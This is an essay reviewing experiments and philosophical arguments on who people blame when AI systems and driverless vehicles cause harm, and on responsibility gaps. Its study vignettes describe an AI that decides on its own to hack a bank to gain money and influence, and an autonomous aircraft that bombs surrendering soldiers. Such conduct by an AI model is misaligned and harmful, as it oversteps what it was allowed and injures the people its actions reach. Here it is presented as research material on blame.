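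Henry's blame rating is weak evidence for this, because the stories changed his behaviour as well as the AI's. He was a "malicious user" who ordered a crime in one version and made a vague request in the other, so he deserved less blame in the second regardless of the AI's autonomy. The AI's rating is better evidence, because the AI hacked the same bank in both versions but received 26 points more blame when it had chosen to do so.

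Giving the AI still more autonomy did not reduce the blame on Henry. In the third version, he tells the AI that he needs money for a political campaign but doesn't ask it to get any, and the AI decides for itself that money would increase its influence. Participants blamed him as much as when he asked for the money, giving him 49 points on average, though their opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points. Blame for the user therefore did not fall steadily as the machine gained autonomy.

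### Swapping the human and the AI

In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. This is close to a human control, because a human and an AI can be compared in the same role.

The human received more blame than the AI in every role. The gap was 40 points when they carried out an order to hack and 20 points when they chose to hack after a vague request. A larger gap for following orders is what one would expect if people think that humans can refuse an order and machines can't. The difference between the two gaps is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ .002, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). But Henry, the human who chose to hack, was rated 93.9 out of 100, and being so close to the maximum may have made the second gap smaller than it would otherwise have been.

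The second and third experiments also used different participants, recruited separately. The reversed story, in which an AI tells a man to rob a bank for its own political campaign, may have struck some participants as absurd or made them wonder why he obeyed.

The bank-loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues give more direct evidence about autonomy, because participants in one of them rated how autonomous each team member was. They rated the human as considerably more autonomous than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about 44% of the extra responsibility they assigned to the human (5.3 of 12.2 points). However, they rated responsibility first and used a similar slider between the two team members for both ratings, so some might have moved the second slider towards the human to be consistent with the first.

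In an earlier study described by Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people gave a robot more blame or credit if it behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour didn't directly contribute to the task. The path model doesn't easily explain this result, since under that model an agent's freedom should matter only if it influenced what happened.

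### What happens when the developer appears?

Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Henry orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses to hack, the developer had skipped proper security tests.

The developer received about 80 points of blame in both cases. When the AI chose to hack, adding the developer reduced Henry's blame from 49.7 to 36.4 and had no reliable effect on the AI's. Total blame rose from 123 to 187 points, so most of the developer's blame was new, much like the taxi company's in Stojilović and colleagues' experiment. When Henry ordered the hack, adding the developer did not reduce his blame.

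Carro and Lagnado also asked participants how likely the losses would have been without each party. Before the developer appeared, participants thought the losses fairly unlikely without the Henry who ordered the hack (24 out of 100). With the developer in the story, they thought the losses would probably have happened without Henry (59). This makes sense, since another of the AI's millions of users could have given the same order. But they still gave Henry 87.5 points of blame, so they didn't excuse him for a crime he intended just because the losses would probably have happened anyway.

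Participants' ratings of the developer fit the path model well. They thought the developer who had seen the test results was better able to foresee the harm than the one who had skipped the tests (80.8 versus 61.7), but they blamed the two about equally. Not knowing about a danger doesn't seem to reduce the blame on a company that should have looked for it, as with John, who threw away the instruction booklet for the treadmill. However, Henry's behaviour also differed between the two stories, which may have affected the comparison. Both developers had also done something wrong, so the experiment can't show how much blame a careful developer would have received.

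In the fifth experiment, the researchers split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and a software tool, which carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, Henry's blame was 28.2, down from 49.7 when the AI was described as a single system. The language model received 69.9 and the tool 79.3. Being closest to the harm did seem to matter here, but the difference was only 9 points and was between two parts of the same machine.

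Carro and Lagnado infer from the fourth experiment that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge other humans. The fifth experiment makes this doubtful, because Henry's blame fell more when the story added another machine component than when it added a human developer. Perhaps a user who makes an innocent request looks less important whenever the story says more about what happened afterward. The sizes of these reductions are also uncertain because they come from comparing separate experiments. Measured from the 45 points Henry got in the first experiment, the fall to 36.4 could easily be chance (p ≈ .17).

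The researchers also report that dividing the AI made it seem less of a cause, with a rating of 68.7 instead of 79.5. But 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The average for the two parts was 73.5, a reduction roughly half as large.

### Does a machine with a mind protect its makers?

People may also blame humans because they think machines lack minds. If so, making a machine seem more able to think and feel should increase the blame it receives and reduce the blame placed on the people behind it.

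Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested both predictions in three studies based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. In the first, 180 participants divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer and 35% to the company. Participants who perceived more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share, about 4 percentage points more for each additional point on a seven-point scale, and gave the company about 3 points less.

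The second study varied how the story described the AI. Some participants read about an AI called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog. Others read about an AI without a name or hobbies. This time, participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7.

| | AI described as a person | AI not described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.03 | 2.36 |
| Programmer | 6.13 | 5.78 |
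| Company | 6.04 | 5.63 |
| Government | 5.23 | 5.02 |

The description increased blame for the AI but didn't reduce it for anyone else. If anything, participants blamed the programmer and the company slightly more, although neither difference was statistically reliable.

In the third study, 101 participants again divided 100% of the blame, this time after reading that an AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was described as a guitar-playing "fun-loving guy" called Tony, its share rose from 6% to 10% and the company's fell from 29% to 23%. Joo reports one-sided p-values of .04 and .045. The usual two-sided test would give about .09 for both.

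So the company benefited from the AI's apparent mind only when participants had to divide a fixed total. Joo suggests that participants found it harder to distinguish between the parties' roles when they rated each one separately. A simpler explanation is that a larger share for the AI has to come from someone else's. A jury also has to divide the fault, so a company that gives its AI a name and a personality may be assigned a smaller share, even if people don't think any better of the company.

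Other studies found a weaker link between perceived mind and blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants how much the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. Their answers were at most weakly related to how much fault they assigned to the AI in the stories (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither reliably different from zero). Joo may have found a stronger relationship because she asked about the particular AI in each story. Someone can think of a chatbot as a mindless tool and still accept that a fictional AI makes decisions.

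Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived mind did not explain why people held the bank employee more responsible when the employee worked with an AI. They think people consider what each team member's role allows it to do, as well as its mental abilities. For example, an AI might be able to understand that a loan is unfair but have no authority to refuse it. Nyilasy and colleagues therefore prefer autonomy as an explanation, drawing on earlier work by Bigman and colleagues (2019).

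People may also infer a mind from the decision they are judging. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports that participants attributed less moral agency to an AI than to a human driver on average (3.06 versus 3.52). But this difference appeared only when the decision was utilitarian (3.30 versus 4.34), and the ratings were nearly the same when the decision followed a moral rule. This suggests that people judge a machine's agency partly by what it decides, rather than bringing a fixed belief about machines to every case.

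### Do people expect too much of machines?

Danielson thought people expect more of an automated train than of a human driver. Someone who believes a machine should never make mistakes will think any crash was preventable, and may blame the machine's maker more. If the cause of the crash is unclear, the same belief could make them suspect that the victim caused it.

The judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's study assigned more fault to the self-driving taxi's side even though they knew its accident rate was ordinary. This is some evidence against this explanation for makers and operators, although some judges may have kept their higher expectations anyway. A better test would tell people that the machine is safer than a human, equally safe or less safe, and ask them to rate its maker's blame. It would also have to make the cause of the crash completely clear in half of the stories.

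The higher expectations may be of companies rather than machines. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. Hans found no support for the idea that jurors blame corporations just because they can afford to pay. When a machine replaces a driver, the most obvious person to judge is gone, and a corporation often takes their place. People could then be applying the high standard they already apply to corporations, without having a special one for machines. Comparing how people judge a robot built by a large firm and an identical one built by a hobbyist would help separate the two explanations.

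People's expectations of the machine fit the results for victims better, since Stojilović's participants were more inclined to suspect the other car when the taxi drove itself. Hans found that jurors were also suspicious of injured people, but that doesn't explain why suspicion would increase when a machine is driving.

### Do people blame victims to keep the world just?

The psychologist Melvin Lerner proposed that people want to believe that everyone gets what they deserve. An innocent victim threatens that belief, and observers can protect it by finding fault with the victim. In an experiment that Alicke describes, Lerner and Simmons (1966) had participants watch a fellow student who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. Participants tended to think worse of the student, especially when the student had accepted the shocks to help others.

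Alicke adds that most accident victims had at least some control over the events leading up to their injury, such as which road they walked along or which job they took. An observer who wants to blame them can therefore nearly always find a reason, even if it is a weak one. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that victim blaming may be an exception to standard models such as the path model.

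The most popular victim-blaming reasons in Danielson's survey fit this idea well, because in each one respondents found fault with the people their own vote would harm. But they may just as easily have decided who was at fault first and voted accordingly. To test whether voting makes respondents harsher, researchers could ask half of them to judge the people on the track before voting and the other half afterwards.

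Belief in a just world may explain why people blame victims, but it doesn't explain why they would blame them more when a machine decides. A worker who dies on a siding is equally innocent whether a driver or a computer chose the track. Punishing a guilty driver may restore an observer's sense of justice, whereas with a machine there is nobody to punish. If so, the victim should get the most extra blame when people can't blame a company or another human. In Stojilović's experiment, however, participants blamed the victim slightly more when a machine decided, even though they also heavily blamed a taxi company, a programmer and a manufacturer.

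Researchers could test this by measuring participants' belief in a just world before they read about the accident. If that belief causes the shift, people who hold it strongly should blame the victim more when a machine decides than when a human does, and people who don't hold it should show little difference.

### Which explanation fits makers, users and victims?

The path model explains most of the results for makers. People blame a company that wrote the machine's rule, failed to test it or released it despite a known danger, all of which the company could have done differently. The model may also explain why replacing a human driver with a machine increased blame for the car and its maker much less in Awad's dilemma than in an avoidable crash. A company can defend a rule for choosing between two terrible outcomes more easily than a car that kills someone for no reason. The high standard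 that jurors apply to corporations may add to the blame, but perceived mind doesn't seem to reduce it.

Both models are needed to explain why people blame users. People blame users less when the manufacturer writes the rule or the user can't override the machine, as expected if they consider what the user could have prevented. But they also blame users who had a manual mode but no time to use it, and users whose minds wandered during hours of supervision. Henry got as much blame for mentioning a political campaign as for asking an AI to get him money. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people may assume humans ultimately remain in control of AI, although they didn't measure this. Blame validation would produce the same pattern, because an observer who wants to blame the user would exaggerate the user's control. Having people rate the user's control before they learn that anyone was hurt would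 help distinguish a mistaken belief about control from an excuse for blaming someone.

Guesses about the facts best explain the small increase in blame for victims in Stojilović's experiment. The increase did not recur among judges who knew what had caused the accident. A trolley case leaves less room for guessing about what the machine did, but people can still imagine why the victims were on the track. If researchers told people that the workers had permission to be there and no warning of the train, and people still blamed the workers more when a machine was in charge, neither the path model nor expectations of the machine could easily explain it.

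## Do the humans who are blamed deserve it?

Companies that build or run a machine often deserve some of the blame they get, because they could have built or run it differently. Users who had no chance to intervene usually don't deserve it, and neither do victims who were simply in the way. Some philosophers argue that when a machine has learned its own behaviour, perhaps nobody deserves the blame.

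### The responsibility gap

The argument dates from 2004, when Matthias asked in *The responsibility gap* who is responsible for what a learning machine does. He argues that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer transfers control of a machine to its operator through the operating manual, which explains what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down the house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

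Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that keeps adjusting itself to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. A system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, so this one doesn't show that anyone built the lift badly. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that they will sometimes cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

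Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, but Sparrow finds nobody to charge. The more autonomous the aircraft is, the less its programmers and commanding officer are responsible for what it does, much as parents stop being responsible for children who have left home. The aircraft can't be responsible either, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

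Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, set out the general argument in three steps:

1. Autonomous machines that learn can't be morally responsible for what they do.
2. In some situations, no programmer, user or owner can justly be held responsible for it either.
3. So these machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

The dispute is over the second premise. The earlier driverless train case helps show when it holds. The train loses its brakes and turns onto a siding, killing one worker instead of five, while its controller can only watch. If the company that built the train wrote a rule to save the larger number, there is no responsibility gap for that rule, because the company knew what the train would do in such an emergency, though not when or to whom.

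There could be a responsibility gap if the train had learned by itself to divert, for instance by practising in simulated emergencies. Even then, the company would have known it was selling a machine that would make such choices. Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a harm to deserve blame for it, and so about whether that knowledge is enough.

Unlike Sparrow's aircraft, the train may have made the right choice. Most people would approve of a human driver who did the same, and a driver who acted rightly deserves no blame for the choice. If nobody deserves blame for it when a human decides, then using a machine hasn't removed any responsibility for the choice, though somebody may still be to blame for the brakes.

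In 2016 the legal scholar John Danaher argued that when an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. If nobody deserves punishment, that desire has no fitting target, which Danaher called a "retribution gap". He warned that people might then punish someone who doesn't deserve it, or lose trust in the law because it punishes no one. A company could also exploit the gap by encouraging people to blame its robot.

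### Are the people who direct a machine responsible for it?

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that a driverless car acts for the people who set its goals, supervise it and can stop or update it, rather than on its own. In his view, they remain responsible in roughly the way a manager is responsible for a subordinate. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, lists five questions that Nyholm uses to identify the humans most responsible. For the train, the answers might be as follows.

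| Nyholm's question | Answer for the train |
|---|---|
| Under whose supervision or control is it operating? | The controller's, though only as an observer in the emergency |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The controller can start it, but nobody can stop it |
| Whose preferences does its driving follow? | The company's, if it wrote the rule |
| Who is best placed to watch what it does? | The controller |
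| Who understands how it works? | The company's engineers |

De Jong objects that the answers can point to different people who aren't working together. When a driverless car takes someone to the shops, the passenger chooses the destination and the car company determines the route, but neither directs the other. If the car crashes, their shares of blame might not add up to what the harm warrants, and it may be impossible to trace who did what if several firms developed the parts and software.

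The worry about shares wrongly assumes that each death comes with a fixed amount of blame to divide. The tracing problem is real, but it is a lack of evidence. An investigator who can't find out which supplier ruined the train's brakes hasn't shown that no supplier did. De Jong's case is stronger when the investigation succeeds and finds only people who each had very little control.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, answers that case by pointing to the earlier decision to hand the task to a machine. She argues that the harm can be attributed to the people who made this decision, even if they later had no control over the machine and didn't foresee what it would do. They include the people who designed the machine and approved it for the task, as well as those who put it to work.

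For Porter, whether they also deserve blame is a separate question. They do if they were negligent, or if they didn't consider moral values when assessing the risk and the machine's purpose didn't justify imposing it. A railway could probably defend introducing driverless trains because they prevent accidents, but it would find it harder to defend introducing them to save on wages on a line where people often work on the track. The controller who started the train was following the timetable and hardly made a decision to delegate anything.

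### Who should pay, and who should be blamed?

There may be good reasons not to make someone pay the full cost of an accident, even if they deserve blame for it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that making manufacturers pay for every crash could stop them from developing driverless cars. If these cars are safer than human drivers, more people would die without them. Even a 5% reduction in road deaths would save hundreds of people a year in a country the size of the United States.

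Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin don't want manufacturers to escape all liability, since the threat of having to pay gives them a reason to make their cars safer. They would also keep full liability for cases like the Ford Pinto, which Ford sold despite knowing it had serious safety defects. Their argument for limiting liability is about the consequences of making companies pay, so it doesn't show that the companies are blameless.

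Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also consider an objection by the philosopher Patrick Lin. If driverless cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 who would otherwise have lived, which looks like sacrificing some people for others. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that what matters is each person's risk when the cars are introduced. If everyone's risk falls, the cars are in everyone's interest, including that of the people they later kill. The reply fails if the risk rises for an identifiable group.

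The train's rule could pass or fail this test, depending on how the jobs are assigned. If the six workers rotate between jobs, each has a five in six chance of being in the larger group when the brakes fail. A rule that diverts the train cuts each worker's chance of dying from 5/6 to 1/6, so all six have reason to want it. But if one of them always works alone on the siding, the rule raises that worker's chance of dying from 0 to 1. The company would have exposed a particular person to a new danger for the benefit of the others. That worker's family would have a much stronger complaint against the company, even though the train did the same thing in both cases.

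Makers could instead require users to watch the machine and take over when necessary, and users could be liable if they didn't. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this only if users can prevent accidents. German cars had about one injury accident for every 1.46 million kilometres driven between 2005 and 2009. If a driverless car does better than that, its user would have to stay alert for perhaps 2 million kilometres to prevent one such accident, which few people could do. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that publicly blaming someone for a death they had no real chance of preventing is a form of defamation, and worse when the state does it. By this standard, the train's controller doesn't deserve blame for failing to intervene.

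Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin still think users bear some responsibility for the risk, because people who use cars know that cars sometimes kill, whether or not a human is driving. But the person whose driverless car hits someone has done nothing that other users haven't and is merely unlucky. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore suggest that all users share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. The equivalent for trains would be a fund, paid into by every driverless railway, that compensates the dead worker's family.

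People who held the passengers of driverless taxis partly responsible for an injury may have had a point, because the passengers had chosen to take part in a risky practice. But that choice would justify a small contribution from every passenger, including those in ordinary taxis, and no extra blame for the one whose taxi hit somebody.

### What if too many people are responsible?

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that accidents involving AI usually have too many responsible people. By "responsible" he means that they have to answer for the harm, which is different from deserving blame. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

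His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and drive on. The child's parents can expect him to explain what happened, and perhaps to apologise. He owes them an explanation even if he can only say that he did his best.

When an autonomous lorry hits a pedestrian, many people are in the position a human driver would have been in. Kiener imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The vehicle skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both have to answer for it, as do any testers, regulators and designers who contributed. Someone whose faulty backup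 system would have caused the crash, but never switched on, does not have to answer for it.

When so many people can be held responsible, making all of them answer is impractical, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that someone can help by volunteering to answer, which lets others hold that person to account without singling anyone out unfairly.

In the train case, the company, the railway, the brake supplier and the safety inspectors would all owe the worker's family an explanation. The company would owe a fuller one than the lorry driver does, because it decided in advance that its train should kill one person to save five, while the driver never meant to hit anyone. "We did our best" isn't an adequate answer to someone asking why the company chose that rule.

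Kiener's conditions may also apply to victims. A track worker has a duty to follow safety rules and contributes to the accident by being on the siding, so the worker might be among those who have to answer for the death. Kiener similarly allows that the child's parents in the lorry case may have to answer for their own conduct. Having to answer isn't the same as being blamed, but the public may not distinguish the two.

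### Could a gap be a good thing?

Most of these replies try to fill the responsibility gap or explain it away. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome one. He is writing about tragic choices, in which someone has to give up one serious moral obligation to meet another. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel guilty about the patient who dies. Danaher also counts trolley cases involving automated vehicles as tragic choices.

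He describes three ways of coping with such choices. We can persuade ourselves that the choice isn't tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or leave it to someone else. Leaving it to another person moves the distress to them, as with content moderators who look at disturbing posts so that others don't have to. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but this helps only if we don't then insist on finding a human to blame for what it chose.

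Danaher restricts the argument to tragic choices and reliable machines. He attributes to Ezio Di Nucci the objection that people who delegate a choice remain fully responsible for the result. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when making the choice would leave a person with guilt whatever they decided. For example, two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field have handed over the decision so that they don't have to make it themselves.

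A train driver who has to choose between one death and five may be haunted by the choice for life. An automated train would spare the driver that, but if it follows the company's rule, the choice has only moved to the people who wrote the rule, who had months to think about it. Danaher recognises that automation can make such trade-offs more explicit, and suggests that we may sometimes prefer a machine that weighs the considerations without showing how.

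That would protect the company's engineers from guilt, but the dead worker's family could no longer find out why the train turned, which Kiener thinks they are owed. Danaher's argument works better for blame than for explanations. We could decide not to punish anyone for a reasonable rule and still require the company to publish it. The argument also doesn't excuse the company for failing to maintain the brakes, since that isn't a tragic choice.

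### A robot pilot in three countries

Kneer and Christen based an experiment on Sparrow's aircraft case to test the psychology behind the retribution gap. Their 307 participants (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) read that a general had sent an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot instead bombed a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either an experienced human or an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

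They considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. The differences in moral responsibility, in standard deviations, were as follows.

| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: AI instead of human | −0.62 | −0.80 | −1.22 |
| General: sent an AI instead of a human | +0.58 | +0.70 | +0.73 |

Participants held an AI pilot less responsible than a human pilot, and they held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The general gave the same order in both versions, so this is a shift in the strict sense. It also looks like a transfer of responsibility from the pilot to the general, because the average of their two ratings didn't differ reliably between versions. Participants rated the two separately, so they could have lowered one rating without raising the other. The average may still have changed a little, because an experiment of this size would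 miss a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation more than half the time.

The results support Danaher's claim that people will hold someone responsible. Participants' ratings for the AI and the general averaged well above the midpoint, but would have been close to the minimum if participants had agreed with Sparrow that nobody was responsible. Kneer and Christen asked about moral responsibility, not punishment, so they didn't test whether people want retribution. They also didn't ask about the company that built EMEX2, which some participants might have held more responsible than the AI or the general.

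Participants even held the AI morally responsible, with an average rating above the midpoint overall, though in Japan it wasn't reliably different from the midpoint. Kneer and Christen find this worrying because almost no philosopher thinks today's machines deserve blame, and a commander or company could take advantage of people's willingness to blame them. They write that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command who work with a machine. But in their own data, participants held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending Woods. They held him less responsible than Woods, but Woods had dropped the bomb.

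The experiment also cannot settle whether the general deserved the extra responsibility, because the results in the table are consistent with opposing views. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps will think people blamed a man who had no control over the aircraft, while someone who agrees with Nyholm will think they correctly blamed the person who sent a machine to make decisions about killing.

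### Does insisting on human responsibility hurt victims?

Danielson thinks the principle behind Sparrow's argument, that only humans can be responsible for life-and-death decisions, could backfire. People who hold it usually mean it as a reason not to let machines make those decisions. But if the machines are introduced anyway, people may still look for a responsible human and blame the ones on the track. Danielson calls this effect perverse and doesn't think it justifies the blame.

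For this to happen, people must accept the principle, it must lead them to look for a human to blame, and they must choose the victim. Danielson has good evidence that people accept something like the principle. In one group's answers about autonomous military aircraft, 54 of 99 votes went to the view that a human should always make the decision when lives are at stake. But this view is about who should decide, and someone can hold it without thinking that every death must be somebody's fault.

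The evidence for the next step is much weaker. In the popular reasons that Danielson reports, respondents who blamed the people on the track said that those people had knowingly taken a risk, not that someone had to be responsible. The student who comes closest to his account wrote that somebody is always responsible when a driverless car kills a child, and began with the parent and the child. The same people answered the questions about aircraft and the train, so Danielson could have checked whether those who demanded a responsible human were also more likely to blame the victims, but he doesn't report this comparison.

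The experiment with mock jurors is a better test because the researchers imposed a version of the principle by ruling that an AI can't bear fault. The rule pushed blame onto some victims, but seldom beyond their proportional share. If the jurors had been allowed to leave some of the fault unassigned, they might not have increased the victims' share at all.

Even if Danielson is right about the psychology, his argument doesn't refute Sparrow's principle. Sparrow requires that someone can *justly* be held responsible, and a worker who was on the siding with permission doesn't meet that requirement. The danger comes from a looser version, that some human must be held responsible, justly or not. A law could avoid this by making the company or the railway responsible in advance, so that nobody has to look for someone to blame.

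This has drawbacks, which de Jong takes from Danaher's earlier paper. It could punish a company for something it couldn't have anticipated, and it might discourage the development of useful machines. It also might not fully protect victims from blame, since people blamed the self-driving taxi's victim slightly more even though they could also blame companies.

### Does it matter whom people blame?

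People who doubt that responsibility gaps exist can't cite as evidence that the public holds commanders and manufacturers responsible while ignoring the public's other judgments. The same participants also hold machines responsible. Other experiments have found that blame depends on whether a driver is called Brad or Bonnie, and on whether an owner had a manual mode that there was no time to use, though neither makes anyone more deserving of blame.

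Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that the desire for retribution can't justify punishing anyone when a robot causes harm and there is no clear candidate for blame. He compares this desire to implicit bias, which people can take responsibility for and try to manage without acting on it. His argument gives a court good reason not to punish the train's controller just because the public is angry, but the court can still consider evidence that the company knew about the brakes, since that makes the company a clear candidate for blame.

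Popular judgments carry some weight when people have a relevant reason for them and still hold them after getting better information. People blame a manufacturer more if it wrote the machine's rule, and this is reasonable because the manufacturer had a choice. Their blame for operators is less robust, since it seems to fall when people learn how hard it is for an operator to take over suddenly from a machine.

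Blame can also be useful when it is undeserved. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) propose treating public blame of AI as a sign that something went wrong in how people designed, deployed or supervised it. Their example is a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that the company used an algorithm it knew had a 90% error rate to deny elderly patients necessary care. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made the decisions. Blaming the algorithm would not settle who was responsible, but the complaints give investigators a reason to ask who chose to use it and what they knew.

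Killoran and Park distinguish three kinds of complaint, each suggesting a different problem. If people say they don't understand why the train turned, the company may have explained its rule badly. If the controller complains that they couldn't stop it, the railway may have given its staff too little control. If people say that no train should ever choose whom to kill, they are objecting to the rule itself, and better software won't resolve that objection.

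Killoran and Park don't test how often such complaints reveal a real fault. People might be just as confused by a train that worked perfectly, and they might condemn a rule that saves lives if they have heard only about the person it killed. A complaint is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish who deserves blame.

Their scheme covers only blame directed at AI, but investigators could use complaints about victims in the same way. If many people say the worker shouldn't have been on the siding, the railway can check what the worker had been told. It may find that the worker had permission to be there and no warning that trains could be diverted. The complaints would then have led the railway to a fault in its own procedures, even though the worker had done nothing to deserve blame.
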